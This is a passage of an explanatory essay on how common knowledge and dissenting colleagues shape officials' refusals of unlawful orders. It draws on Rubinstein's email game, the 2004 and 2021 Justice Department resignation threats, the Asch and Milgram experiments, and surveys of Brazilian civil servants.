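Lewis traces common knowledge to an event, such as a remark at a table. The event gives everyone present reason to believe that it happened, reason to believe that everyone else present has the same reason, and grounds for some further conclusion, such as that the speaker objects. Nobody has to think through an endless list of who knows what. Aumann's definition uses a list of situations that begins with the actual one and every situation that Helen or Martin cannot rule out. The list then grows to include every situation that either of them could not rule out if one of those were the actual one, and so on until there is nothing new to add. A fact is common knowledge if it is true in every situation on the list. After the friend's first two whispers, the list still contains a situation in which Helen is content with the order, although she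 and Martin both know that she is not.

### The unanswered email

In *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), the economist Ariel Rubinstein considers two players who want to coordinate, but only one of them learns which situation they are in. No matter how many statements of the form "I know that you know that I know" are true, as long as the number is finite, the players will not act as they would if the situation were common knowledge.

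Helen and Martin can illustrate his argument. Only Helen has read the annex that settles whether the order is lawful. Before she read it, both put the chance that the order was lawful at 51 per cent, the figure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. If the order is unlawful, the payoffs are the same as above. If it is lawful, anyone who refuses loses at least a point, whatever the other person does. If the annex shows that the order is unlawful, Helen's computer automatically emails Martin's, his computer confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a one in a hundred chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Helen and Martin can each see only how many messages their own computer has sent.

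If the order is lawful, Helen's computer sends nothing and she complies. If Martin receives nothing, either the order is lawful, which had a prior probability of 0.51, or it is unlawful and the first message got lost, which had a prior probability of 0.49 × 0.01, or 0.0049. The first explanation is about a hundred times more likely, so he complies.

Suppose the order is unlawful, and Helen's computer has sent its message but received no reply. Either her message got lost, which had a probability of 0.01, or it arrived and the reply got lost, which had a probability of 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099. It is therefore slightly more likely than not that Martin heard nothing, in which case he complies. Helen needs a three-quarters chance that he will refuse before she refuses herself, and the chance is below one half, so she complies. If Martin has replied and heard nothing more, he makes the same calculation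 about her. The argument repeats for every further message, so they comply even after two hundred confirmations. If messages could never get lost, the order's unlawfulness would be common knowledge, and they could reasonably refuse together.

The problem arises because the messages depend on one another, so whoever sent the last unanswered message always thinks it slightly more likely that the message was lost than that the reply was.

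### How much knowledge people need

Hardly anyone would behave like this. After a dozen confirmations, most people would refuse or pick up the telephone. *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) treats perfect common knowledge as an ideal that people never reach when they ordinarily coordinate, and holds that they rely on rules of thumb instead. One is to gather everyone and have them declare their willingness face to face. Another, good enough for a group of three, is for one member to tell the other two that she is willing and hear the same from them.

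Paternotte (2011), in *Being realistic about common knowledge*, argues that existing accounts either demand too much of people with limited minds or are too weak to describe the state such people are in. His own version, built on Lewis's, is equivalent to one stated in probabilities. On such an account, a fact is common knowledge if everybody thinks it sufficiently likely, thinks it sufficiently likely that everybody else does, and so on. In the case of Helen and Martin, the threshold for "sufficiently likely" is three quarters.

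The result changes if both of them get the news in the same way. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge" (2003)* adds a mediator who informs the two players symmetrically. If messages fail rarely enough, the players can coordinate on the riskier and better course with only mutual knowledge. In Helen and Martin's case, suppose a mediator emails each of them separately that the order is unlawful, and each message arrives with a probability of 0.99. When Helen receives hers, she thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that Martin received his. If both intend to refuse on receiving the message, her confidence is well above the three quarters she needs to refuse. With these payoffs they could refuse together even if one message in four got lost.

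So officials don't need perfect common knowledge, and the email game poorly predicts what two friends in an office would do. It does show the weakness of news that passes from one person to the next and must be confirmed at each step. *Faulty Communication*, a variation on Rubinstein's game, finds that the result survives with more than two players who hold public meetings but never all meet together, as often happens in large agencies.

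Common knowledge also matters less to some officials than to others. An instigator doesn't need it, and a lawyer with a threshold of 1 needs only to see one refusal. It matters most where everybody is waiting, as in the office where all ten lawyers have a threshold of 1. Promising to refuse if somebody else does is much less risky than refusing, and two such promises, made openly, would be enough to get all ten to refuse.

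### A meeting, a private talk, a memo and a compartment

*Culture, Circles, and Commercials* (Chwe, 1998) argues that we should understand many cultural practices by how well they generate common knowledge, as well as by what they mean. Chwe uses this idea to explain the power of mass ceremonies, the usefulness of talking in inward-facing circles, and the tendency of companies to advertise "social" goods on popular and expensive television programmes. *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities*, by Postrel, illustrates Chwe's later book, *Rational Ritual* (2001), with a presidential inauguration. Everyone watching knows who the president is, and knows that everyone else watching knows it too. Chwe thinks such rituals can help an insurgent authority as much as an existing one, because people are more willing to support either if others do.

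The nine lawyers in the earlier example sat round a table, where they all saw that nobody objected and saw that the others had noticed it too. Their apparent agreement became common knowledge, although six of them had private doubts. A lawyer who objected the next day would have had to contradict something the whole office had witnessed.

An objection can travel by several routes, and they differ in who ends up knowing what.

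| Where she objects | Who learns of it | Who knows that others have learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| At the meeting | Everyone in the room | Everyone in the room |
| In a private talk | One colleague | Only the two of them |
| In a memo to the general counsel | The general counsel and anyone he shows it to | The writer and the general counsel |
| Inside a secret compartment | Those with clearance who are present | The same people, if they know who else has clearance |

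Private talks are a slow substitute for a meeting. It would take fifteen conversations for each of the six doubters to talk to all the others, and each would then know that there were six. But suppose each will refuse only if she expects at least two others to refuse. After the first lawyer talks to the second, she knows that the second has heard of one other doubter, herself, but she can't tell whether the second has talked to anyone else. As far as the first knows, the second is still one doubter short of the two she needs, and each of the six could reason the same way about the rest. In a five-minute meeting, all six would see that the others also knew how many doubters there were.

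If six officials each send the general counsel a private memo, none of them learns that the others object, just as if they had visited his office separately. He can even tell each of them that she is the only one who objects. Copying a memo to the whole office would make the objection nearly as public as raising it in a meeting, which is probably one reason superiors dislike the practice.

Even at the meeting, one objection reveals only one person's doubts. If the colleague who knew the statute best had spoken, the other five doubters would still not have known about one another. But each would have known that someone had objected and that everyone had heard it, which makes it easier to speak second. If she had added, "Who else thinks so?", a few raised hands could have shown all of them how many shared her doubts.

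In a secret compartment, superiors decide who may hear an objection. People outside may assume that someone competent has settled the question because an official opinion exists, even though they have never seen it. But a small compartment whose members know one another can create common knowledge about as well as nine people around a table can, as a 2004 dispute at the United States Justice Department showed.

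### March 2004

In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept certain international communications and to collect records of telephone and internet traffic without court orders. He renewed the authorisation every 30 to 60 days, and each time the attorney general certified that it was legal. The inspectors general of five departments and agencies later examined the programme (Offices of Inspectors General, 2009). They conducted about 200 interviews and drew on officials' notes from the time. Several central figures, including the attorney general, John Ashcroft, and his chief of staff, David Ayres, did not give interviews.

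At first only three Justice Department lawyers took part, and one of them, John Yoo, wrote the legal opinions alone. No other lawyer in the department reviewed them. The White House controlled access, and its counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and the Vice President's counsel, David Addington, were in effect the gatekeepers. The secrecy protected Yoo's reasoning from criticism. Valerie Caproni, the general counsel of the FBI, was cleared in autumn 2003 and gave the programme little thought because the department's Office of Legal Counsel had found it lawful. When she eventually read Yoo's opinion, she saw the problem at once. Patrick Philbin, a Justice Department lawyer, had told her he was frustrated that the tight restrictions kept him from talking to anybody about it.

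Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, had concluded that Yoo's opinions did not adequately support the programme. In December 2003 Goldsmith asked the White House to clear James Comey, the deputy attorney general, because he thought he would need Comey's help to make the case. According to his notes, Addington and Gonzales "bristle[d]" at the idea, but they gave way in late January. Comey came to share the lawyers' concerns, and on 1 March he told Robert Mueller, the FBI director, who had not heard of them before. On 4 March Ashcroft agreed with Comey over lunch. A few hours later Ashcroft went into hospital, and Comey took over his powers.

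At noon on 9 March, Vice President Dick Cheney suggested that the President might have to renew the programme without the department's approval, and Mueller answered, "I could have a problem with that." Later that day Comey refused to certify the programme as it stood. On the evening of 10 March, Gonzales and the White House chief of staff, Andrew Card, went to Ashcroft's bedside with the new authorisation. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin got there first. Ashcroft, who was on morphine and had had surgery the day before, set out his objections and pointed to Comey as the person who now had the authority. Mueller arrived moments after Gonzales and Card had left, and Comey told him what had happened.

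The scene fits Lewis's account closely. Three senior lawyers watched it together, each knowing that the others were watching, and it gave them a grievance they could describe to colleagues without mentioning anything classified. Daniel Levin, an adviser to Ashcroft, called the White House's conduct there "outrageous" and was willing to resign over that alone.

Comey and Goldsmith both drafted resignation letters shortly after the hospital visit. When Comey went to the White House at about eleven that night, Card was already worried by reports that many people were going to resign. On 11 March the President signed the authorisation with Gonzales's certification in place of the attorney general's. Levin gave Comey a signed resignation letter to use however Comey saw fit. Ayres asked Goldsmith not to resign yet, so that Ashcroft could have the chance to resign first, and Comey testified that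 Ayres had asked him to wait as well. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 March, Mueller wrote by hand that he would have to withdraw the FBI from the programme, and would resign if the President ordered it to continue without further legal advice from the attorney general.

Later that morning Comey spent about fifteen minutes alone with the President and told him that Mueller was about to resign. Bush sent for Mueller, said he didn't want him to go, and told him to work out the legal problems with Comey and the others. The inspectors general conclude that this instruction averted mass resignations. The White House cleared at least three more Justice Department lawyers that day. On 17 March the President decided to narrow the programme, and signed the first change two days later. Gonzales first told the inspectors general that he could not say whether the threatened resignations had affected the decision,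 and later that they were not the reason. The inspectors general could not interview others at the White House about it.

The legal doubts spread from person to person through argument. Goldsmith and Philbin persuaded Comey, and Comey persuaded Ashcroft and alerted Mueller. The willingness to resign seems to have spread less in this way. Comey and Goldsmith wrote their letters at about the same time, and Mueller had warned Cheney before either of them wrote. Mueller's letter made his departure depend on legal advice and didn't mention what anyone else might do. These men's thresholds seem to have been at or near zero, so they hardly needed common knowledge to decide. Levin's letter was closer to a contribution to a joint threat. He left Comey to use it when Comey thought it would help change the White House's mind.

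The people most likely to have joined a cascade were those who could not judge the programme themselves. Comey told a senator that Ayres had been prepared to resign, although Ashcroft complained on 10 March that the White House would not clear Ayres for the programme. Comey believed that much of his own staff would have followed him. Nobody can check this, because the President gave way first, and at least one of Comey's predictions looks doubtful. He listed James Baker, who headed the office that applied for surveillance warrants, among those ready to go, but Baker told the inspectors general that he had considered resigning and decided to stay. He did so partly to protect the lawyers in his office and partly because he feared what it would mean if the White House were willing to tolerate mass resignations.

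The refusal also did not spread to the NSA. Its director, Michael Hayden, consulted his senior staff and decided to continue without the department's certification. Congressional leaders had seemed supportive, the department had approved the programme for two and a half years, and his own lawyers told him it was legal. Even Comey decided on 12 March not to order the FBI to stop cooperating, after Goldsmith advised that the President's view of the law bound the whole executive branch. The department went on taking part in a programme that Comey and Goldsmith had refused to certify.

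Secrecy discouraged resignations in another way. Goldsmith recalled great concern that they would "spark a panic" that might expose the programme. Ayres's request would have produced a more impressive joint resignation, but it also kept those who were ready from going first. If the President had not backed down, each might have waited for a man who was still in hospital.

Goldsmith and the White House also ran into the problem Rubinstein described, in which a sender cannot be sure that a message has been received. On 5 March Goldsmith sent the White House a memorandum about Comey's taking over Ashcroft's duties. On 11 March a deputy White House counsel telephoned, "yelling and screaming" by Goldsmith's account, to complain that nobody had told the White House. A Justice Department lawyer retrieved the fax confirmation from a waste basket, and the next day the deputy counsel conceded that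 the memorandum had arrived.

### 3 January 2021

In the second episode, the department's leaders kept the dispute quiet for almost a week, although it involved no secret programme. After losing the 2020 election, President Donald Trump pressed the acting attorney general, Jeffrey Rosen, and his deputy, Richard Donoghue, to "just say that the election was corrupt". Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the civil division, drafted a letter urging Georgia officials to call a special session of the legislature. According to PBS's *Senate report details Trump's effort to overturn the 2020 presidential election*, Donoghue replied that there was "no chance" he would sign it.

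Rosen and Donoghue then told only one other senior colleague, Steven Engel, who headed the Office of Legal Counsel. Talking Points Memo's *Rosen, Donoghue, And Clark* reports that they did not tell the rest of the leadership because they thought the news could "create panic", the same fear Goldsmith had described in 2004. Around New Year, Clark told Rosen that Trump had asked him whether he would take over as acting attorney general, and that he had to answer by 4 January.

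On Sunday 3 January, Donoghue held a conference call with the assistant attorneys general, who run the department's divisions. He later testified to the House committee investigating the attack on the Capitol that he had asked them what they would do if Clark took over, and had told them they could reply privately after the call. The head of the civil rights division immediately said he would not stay. The others then said much the same, one after another.

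Donoghue took the result to the Oval Office that evening. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Subverting Justice*, quoted in Common Dreams (2021), records that he and another official told Trump that all the assistant attorneys general would resign if Clark replaced Rosen, and that U.S. attorneys and others might follow. In the House committee's account of the meeting, described in E&E News' *Report details Jeffrey Clark's last-ditch plea to Trump*, Donoghue asked Trump what would happen if there were hundreds of resignations within 48 hours, and Engel said that Clark would be leading a "graveyard". The White House counsel, Pat Cipollone, also threatened to resign, and Trump left Rosen in place.

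Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who opposed Clark. The committee's Democrats wrote the Senate report, and Axios' *Senate panel releases most detailed report yet on Trump's DOJ pressure campaign* (2021) notes that they interviewed three former senior officials. Clark declined a voluntary interview. Clark (2026), answering senators' written questions, still refused to waive the privileges he claims over his dealings with the President. ABC 17 News' *Justice official accused Trump of using DOJ to push election fraud claims* reports, from people briefed on the matter, that about half a dozen officials had signalled that they would resign, whereas Donoghue's "hundreds" was a forecast of how many would.

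Donoghue asked everyone the same question at the same time, and everyone heard the answers, whereas the friend had whispered to Helen and Martin. Within minutes, an assistant attorney general who would have hated to leave alone knew that others would leave with her, which she might not have learned from several days of private talks. The officials also promised to leave only if Trump replaced Rosen, so nobody had to go first.

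The call was a cascade if the first answer changed what later speakers said, for example if some would otherwise have stayed or asked for time to think. If they would all have promised to resign anyway, the call only revealed an agreement that already existed. Donoghue had offered to take replies privately, and text messages sent before anyone spoke would have helped to show what each person would have chosen alone. But the first speaker replied quickly, so the rest answered in public.

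Agreement seems the more likely explanation for most of them. They had strong reasons of their own to object to Clark's plan, and they had little to lose by resigning, because all were political appointees whose jobs would probably end with the administration seventeen days later. Career officials twenty years from their pensions would have risked much more.

In both episodes, officials learned that they agreed and used that knowledge, but neither fits Kuran's picture of a majority who had long pretended to support something. The assistant attorneys general had not been hiding their objections to Clark's promotion, because Rosen and Donoghue had not told them about it. Goldsmith and Comey had told the White House plainly what they thought.

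The department came close to a better test. Patrick Hovakimian, an aide to Rosen, had drafted an email to the department's senior officials in case Trump dismissed Rosen. In it he announced that he and Donoghue were resigning immediately, but he did not ask anyone to follow. He called the decision whether to resign "a highly individual question, informed by personal and family circumstances". The recipients would all have learned at once that two colleagues had resigned, and each would have had to decide whether to do the same. Rosen kept his job, and Hovakimian never sent the email.

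## What one dissenter changes in experiments

Nobody can rerun 3 January 2021 without Hovakimian's email, but psychologists can make that kind of comparison in a laboratory. They compare how people behave in a group with one dissenter and in an otherwise identical group without one. Their subjects risk far less than officials do, but experimenters can test whether a dissenter helps others resist the group because he is right or only because they are no longer alone, which no episode at the Justice Department could show.

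### A minority of one

The psychologist Solomon Asch seated groups of seven to nine male students in a classroom and asked each to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a standard line. All but one of the students were secretly working for him. In 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer, and the real subject, who sat next to last, answered after hearing all but one of the others. Asch (1956) explains in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* that he told his helpers not to look at the subject or act surprised at his answers, so the pressure came almost entirely from their unanimity. People who judged the lines alone were right more than 99 per cent of the time.

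In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) reports that his 123 subjects gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8 per cent of the time. About a quarter of them never did, while a few did so nearly every time. The error rate rose from 3.6 per cent against one opponent to 13.6 per cent against two and 31.8 per cent against three, but was no higher against fifteen.

Subjects with one truthful partner made about a quarter as many errors as those facing a unanimous majority. Those with a partner felt warmly towards him and said he gave them confidence, but they denied that he was the reason they had resisted the majority.

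The partner's help did not always last. In one version, he answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority. Until then, 18 of 27 subjects made no errors. Afterward, subjects erred about as often as those who had never had a partner. In another version, the experimenter announced beforehand that the partner would leave early for an appointment with the dean, and errors rose less after he left. By analogy, a general counsel who talks the first objector into withdrawing her objection may silence her colleagues more effectively than one who transfers her, though a transfer could frighten them in a way that an appointment with the dean would not.

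### Company or evidence

A truthful partner helps the subject in two ways. His answer is evidence about which answer is correct, which is an informational influence. He also keeps the subject from being the only one to disagree with the group, which eases the reputational pressure that psychologists call normative social influence. Asch tried to separate the two effects by having some dissenters give wrong answers that differed from the majority's.

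When the majority chose the worst line and the dissenter chose one closer to the truth, the majority's effect fell by about a third, and most of the remaining errors were moderate ones like the dissenter's. When the majority chose the moderately wrong line and the dissenter the worst one, errors fell to 9 per cent, about as low as with a truthful partner. This dissenter showed the subject that somebody else was willing to disagree, though he could hardly have taught him the right answer. The subject may also have concluded that people in the room could misjudge lines, so the result does not rule out informational influence altogether.

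In 1971 Vernon Allen and John Levine tested a dissenter who sided with the subject but was a poor witness. Macmillan's *12.6 Conformity*, a textbook chapter, describes a man who wore thick glasses and complained that he could not see the lines very well. Subjects still conformed less than they did against a unanimous group, though a partner with good eyesight reduced conformity further. The poorly sighted partner helped mostly by keeping subjects from being alone, while the competent partner also gave them evidence that they were right. In the agency's meeting, a trainee whose reading of the statute nobody would rely on might therefore have made it easier for the others to object, but the colleague who knew the statute best would have helped them more.

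Asch also had subjects write down their answers after hearing the others speak, which is the closest he came to Kuran's secret ballot. According to *Socially Shared Feelings of Imminent Recall*, conformity decreased significantly. These subjects heard the same wrong answers as those who answered aloud, so the decrease must come from reduced reputational pressure.

His interviews point to both influences. Some subjects quickly decided that the majority was right. Others took their disagreement as a sign of a personal defect they had to hide. Some suspected that the rest of the group was just following the first speaker, but went along anyway. According to an article from the British Psychological Society, many subjects who sometimes agreed with the group said they had been certain all along that it was wrong. These people were falsifying their beliefs. A few subjects thought the majority was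 probably right but felt obliged to report what they saw.

### How Asch's findings have held up

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, cite a review of 44 strict replications of Asch's experiment, which had an average error rate of 25 per cent, somewhat below his. In their own replication in Bern, with 202 usable subjects who each faced five of the researchers' helpers, the error rate was 33 per cent. It fell to 25 per cent when they paid a Swiss franc for each correct answer, so some subjects still conformed even though it lost them money.

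Officials disagree about law and policy, which are less clear-cut than the length of a line. Franzen and Mader also asked five political questions, with the helpers answering first. When the helpers said Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of subjects agreed, compared with 29 per cent when the helpers said the opposite. The average difference over the five questions was 38 percentage points. The subjects answered aloud, so we cannot know from the experiment how many had changed their minds and how many were only going along with the helpers.

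Critics mostly dispute the lesson textbooks draw from Asch's experiments. *Manufacturing Pessimism* points out that about 68 per cent of the answers were independent, and the British Psychological Society's article criticises textbooks for omitting the 95 per cent of subjects who defied the majority at least once. *Rethinking conformity and imitation* uses the effect of a partner to support the critics' case, noting that subjects disagreed with the majority 95 per cent of the time when more than 80 per cent of the group, but not all of it, backed the wrong answer.

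The share of subjects who never conformed is a poor guide to how many officials would refuse an order alone, because the subjects risked almost nothing by telling strangers that a line looked longer. If a quarter of officials would refuse alone, about 94 per cent of ten-person offices would contain at least one instigator. Lone refusals in government would then be common, and they plainly aren't.

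### Two colleagues who refuse

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale come closer to an official's situation than Asch's do, because the subjects had to resist someone in authority rather than their equals. An experimenter ordered men from the New Haven area to give a learner in the next room a stronger electric shock after each mistake, in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an accomplice who received no shocks but protested more and more insistently.

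*Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (Milgram 1965) compares three sets of 40 men. In the first, the subject was the only teacher. In the second, he had two fellow teachers who, like the learner, were accomplices. One refused to continue after the 150-volt shock, when the learner first protested vehemently, and the other after the 210-volt shock. The experimenter failed to bring either back and ordered the subject to go on alone. In the third set, the two fellow teachers obeyed throughout and told any subject who wavered that he couldn't quit. The table gives the number of men who stopped at each stage.

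| Last shock the subject gave | Only teacher | Two colleagues refuse | Two colleagues obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195 volts or less | 8 | 13 | 5 |
| 210 volts, when the second colleague refuses | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 225 to 435 volts | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| 450 volts (obeyed to the end) | 26 | 4 | 29 |

The two refusals undermined the experimenter's authority more than any of the other variations Milgram had completed, of which there were about twenty. The second refusal seems to have mattered more than the first. By 195 volts, five more men had stopped than in the baseline. Twelve more then stopped as soon as the second colleague did, at a point where nobody in the other two groups gave up. It looks as if many subjects needed to see two people refuse before they would. But by then they had also been thinking about the first refusal for several shocks, and the experiment had no condition with only one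 refuser.

Obedient colleagues made little difference. Three more men obeyed to the end than in the baseline, which could easily be chance. Milgram suggests that anyone who would give in to his peers had already given in to the experimenter. If the same is true of offices, an official whose colleagues all comply is about as likely to obey as one who faces the boss alone. A superior would then gain little from having everyone comply, but could lose a great deal when someone refuses.

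Milgram lists eight reasons why the refusals might have worked, and they mix informational influence with reputational pressure. The refusers gave the subject the idea of stopping and confirmed his suspicion that the shocks were wrong. They also stayed in the room, so he could expect them to disapprove of every further shock. One man said he quit because he did not want to seem "callous and cruel" to them. The subject also saw that the refusers suffered no consequences and that responsibility for the shocks now fell on him alone. Because all of this happened at once, the experiment shows a very large effect but not which reason produced it.

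Preference falsification explains less of the refusers' effect. Many obedient subjects told the experimenter that they wanted to stop, but kept going. There was also little doubt that subjects privately preferred to give weaker shocks. When Milgram let another 40 men choose the shocks themselves, the strongest shock they gave averaged 82.5 volts, against 368 volts for men under orders. The two refusers therefore helped people act on an objection that many of them would have stated anyway.

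Of the 36 men who defied the experimenter, 27 said they would have stopped without their colleagues' example, and only four named it as the critical factor. But only 14 of 40 stopped in the baseline, so about half of the 27 were probably mistaken. Officials who say they would have resigned whatever their colleagues did, including those on Donoghue's conference call, could be making the same mistake.

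The refusals also made one man more determined to continue. He felt the pressure to quit, but he worried about how long the experimenter would need to finish the work if everyone left, so he continued in order to help. Another obedient subject decided that the refusers had lost control of themselves.

According to archival evidence in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, Milgram refined his procedure to draw out high compliance, so the baseline of 26 in 40 is not a natural rate of obedience. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* notes that a clear majority obeyed to the end in only some of his 24 conditions. These criticisms matter less for the comparison between the three sets of men, because the same experimenter's script applied to all of them. High obedience is also easy to reproduce. In *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, 35 of 40 people pressed all ten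 buttons on a shorter version of the machine. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* followed experiments by the same researcher in which only 27 of about 800 volunteers refused orders to give real shocks.

The effect of a single refuser is less certain. In 2009 Jerry Burger published a partial replication of Milgram's obedience experiment, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons. In one condition, a second teacher refused at 90 volts, before the learner had demanded to be let out. Of the subjects who saw this, 63 per cent were ready to go past 150 volts, compared with 70 per cent of those who did not. Chance could explain the difference. A lone refusal may achieve little if it comes before the harm is obvious to the others.

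### How large a minority changes a convention

In Asch's experiments, a single ally was enough because the subject could already see the right answer. Changing a whole group's routine takes more people. For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the researchers paired the members at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they did not. Nobody could see what the other pairs chose. Each group soon settled on one name.

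The researchers then added helpers who always used a different name. In five groups, helpers made up less than 25 per cent of the total, and by the last round an average of 6 per cent of the other members had adopted the new name. In the other five, helpers made up between 25 and 31 per cent, and most of the other members switched. In one comparison, the group that switched had one more helper than the group that did not.

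The researchers' model assumes that people choose whichever name seems most likely to succeed, based on about the last 12 rounds. The share of people who insist on a new name therefore matters a great deal. By a rough calculation, if 15 per cent of a group insists on the new name and nobody else uses it, the chance that a given member met it in at least seven of the last 12 rounds is about one in 1,500. At 25 per cent, the chance is about one in 70. Each convert makes further conversions more likely, as long as new converts arrive faster than old ones drift back.

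The players switched because they were paid for matching. Informational influence and fear of disapproval explain the switch poorly, because no name was correct and the players hardly knew one another. They also had no private objection to the old name, so the experiment does not test preference falsification. It is a better comparison for a change in office custom than for a refusal. For example, if the agency's lawyers never put legal doubts in writing, one who starts doing so may look eccentric, but several who persist could make it normal.

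Centola and colleagues warn that 25 per cent is not a universal figure. The helpers in their experiment never gave up, but real minorities do. Centola told Scientific American, in *The 25% Revolution*, that a minority of 24 per cent sees little effect and that its members may quit without knowing how close they are. A superior can also shrink the minority. In an office of 24 with six determined objectors, replacing one of them with a compliant newcomer cuts it from 25 to 21 per cent, the size of the largest minority that failed in the experiment.

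### Careers, colleagues and lawful orders

Milgram paid his subjects $4.50 on arrival, whatever they did, so a man who walked out lost nothing. His two refusers sat safely in a corner of the laboratory. An official who refuses may lose her post, and if her agency quickly suspends her, her example could discourage the colleagues watching. Milgram's 4 in 40 is therefore closer to the best case for a refusal cascade than to a forecast. On the other hand, officials may care much more about an unlawful order than students do about the lengths of lines. One franc changed some answers in Bern, and the wish to be right about something important could change more.

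It also matters that officials know one another. Franzen and Mader leave open whether friends exert more pressure than strangers or make dissent more acceptable. At one of Asch's three colleges, the helpers were often the subject's acquaintances or friends, but he did not control for this. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), a study of conformity in AI models, cites a 1990 experiment in which people conformed 58 per cent of the time when the wrong majority belonged to their own group and 8 per cent when it belonged to another. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a Bosnian replication of Asch that found a difference in the same direction. Compliance by nearby colleagues should therefore influence an official more than compliance in another department, and their dissent probably should too.

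The legal setting is a larger difference between Milgram's experiment and government. Milgram's experimenter had no legal authority over his subjects, who had sworn no oath. An official who thinks she owes obedience to an elected government may see two others refuse and still carry on, like the man who stayed to help finish the experiment.

Legal questions are often hard, and difficulty changes how people use one another's answers. Franzen and Mader describe a study by Robert Baron and colleagues in which 90 people tried to identify figures they had been shown, alongside two helpers who gave wrong answers. The prospect of a $20 prize for accuracy roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was difficult. The increase suggests informational influence, in which people who want to be right rely more on others when they cannot judge for themselves. The sample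 was small, however, and other studies of payment have found different results. Almost any dissenter may help when an order is plainly unlawful, even one as unconvincing as the man with thick glasses, but when the statute is ambiguous, the others are more likely to ask whether the dissenter knows the law.

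## What surveys and signed protests show about civil servants

In 2023 six researchers invited 296,048 Brazilian civil servants, about half of the federal workforce, to say what they would do if a political superior made an undemocratic demand. Under President Jair Bolsonaro, who had just left office, political appointees had taken over agencies that used to be non-political. In earlier interviews, officials had told the researchers about threats and lawsuits against those who resisted. Respondents therefore knew far better than Asch's or Milgram's subjects what an official risks by resisting, although the order was hypothetical.

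### Colleagues and complaint channels in Brazil

Costa Silveira, Lotta and colleagues, in *The Organizational Dynamics of Bureaucratic Resistance to Undemocratic Pressures* (forthcoming), ran a conjoint experiment, in which people judge invented situations whose details vary at random. Four details of the workplace varied: whether colleagues supported the official, whether a professional association did, how much expertise the agency had, and whether it had a trustworthy channel for complaints. The 2,481 people who finished the survey made six judgements each, 14,886 in total. Because the details were assigned at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one by comparing the average answers with and without it.

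Support from colleagues, support from professional associations and credible complaint channels each made people more willing to resist openly. Disagreement among colleagues made them less willing to resist silently. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes open resistance as speaking out through established forums and silent resistance as sabotage, so open resistance would often be objection rather than refusal. Neither its account nor the study's abstract gives the size of the effects, so support from colleagues might sway only a few officials or a large share of them.

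Fewer than one in a hundred of those invited finished the survey. People who care about resisting such orders were probably more likely to answer, so the survey is a poor guide to how many Brazilian officials would resist. This bias matters less for the comparisons, since the same people judged workplaces with and without supportive colleagues. The survey's timing is a more serious problem, because a left-wing government was in power by 2023. Officials could speak more freely about the Bolsonaro years, but they could also claim, without risk, that they would have been brave.

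Disagreement among colleagues may discourage silent resistance because an official can't easily work slowly in secret when the person at the next desk supports the order. That colleague might report the delay or finish the work herself. This risk of exposure doesn't apply to an official who objects openly. Complaint channels may work differently from colleagues' support, because a safe way to object makes going first less risky and so lowers an official's threshold even if nobody else has refused. In the ten-lawyer office that stopped at one refusal, a small drop in everyone's threshold was enough for all ten to refuse.

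A smaller experiment in Brazil had somewhat different results. In *Bureaucratic activism in times of democratic backsliding*, Silveira and Lotta presented hypothetical scenarios to 609 officials who had worked in the environmental and indigenous agencies under Bolsonaro. They found, preliminarily, that support from colleagues encouraged informal resistance, such as sabotage, whereas in the larger study it encouraged open resistance. Support from unions encouraged formal resistance, such as putting technical advice on the record against a minister's wishes. Perhaps officials in agencies that Bolsonaro's appointees treated as enemies thought it too dangerous to object openly, even alongside colleagues. If so, support from colleagues would lead to open objections in some ministries and hidden sabotage in others, and only the open objections could encourage other officials to resist.

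### Counting views that people hide

Officials who hide their views from a director may also hide them from a researcher. A list experiment avoids this problem by never asking anyone for the sensitive answer. Suppose a researcher gives half of an agency's lawyers three harmless statements: that they worked past eight last week, that they would like a larger office, and that they have applied for a transfer. Each lawyer says only how many are true. The other half get the same three plus a fourth, that they would drag out work on an order they thought undemocratic. If the first group's average is 1.4 and the second's is 1.7, the difference of 0.3 implies that about 30 per cent of the lawyers would drag out the work, without revealing which ones.

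*Survey Experiments in Brazilian Public Administration*, a guide for researchers, recommends list experiments for reducing social desirability bias, the tendency to give the respectable answer. They can also measure preference falsification. If a list experiment suggested that 30 per cent of an agency's lawyers agreed with the sensitive fourth statement, but only 10 per cent of a third group admitted it when asked directly, about 20 per cent of the agency would be hiding their agreement. A lawyer who answers "four" reveals agreement with the sensitive statement, so the harmless statements must be ones that few people would agree with in full. The estimates are also imprecise. With 557 people split in half, and answers that typically vary by one statement, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way.

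Lobo, Marinho and colleagues (2025), in *Bureaucrats' willingness to resist democratic backsliding*, ran two list experiments on 557 Brazilian government treasury attorneys while a far-right president was in office. They found that many were willing to shirk if given antidemocratic directives, and that fewer would go as far as sabotage. Willingness to resist, particularly through sabotage, was greater among attorneys who were not political appointees and who saw their role as autonomous.

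These attorneys were in much the same position as the nine lawyers with the memorandum, and many of them were apparently less obedient than they looked. But colleagues seldom notice shirking, so it is unlikely to start a cascade. The study measured how willing the attorneys were to resist quietly, which is little evidence of whether a colleague's refusal would lead them to object openly. A list experiment could test that too, if the researcher told half of the respondents that two colleagues had refused and checked whether the hidden share was higher in that half.

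### Who speaks up and who leaves in Israel

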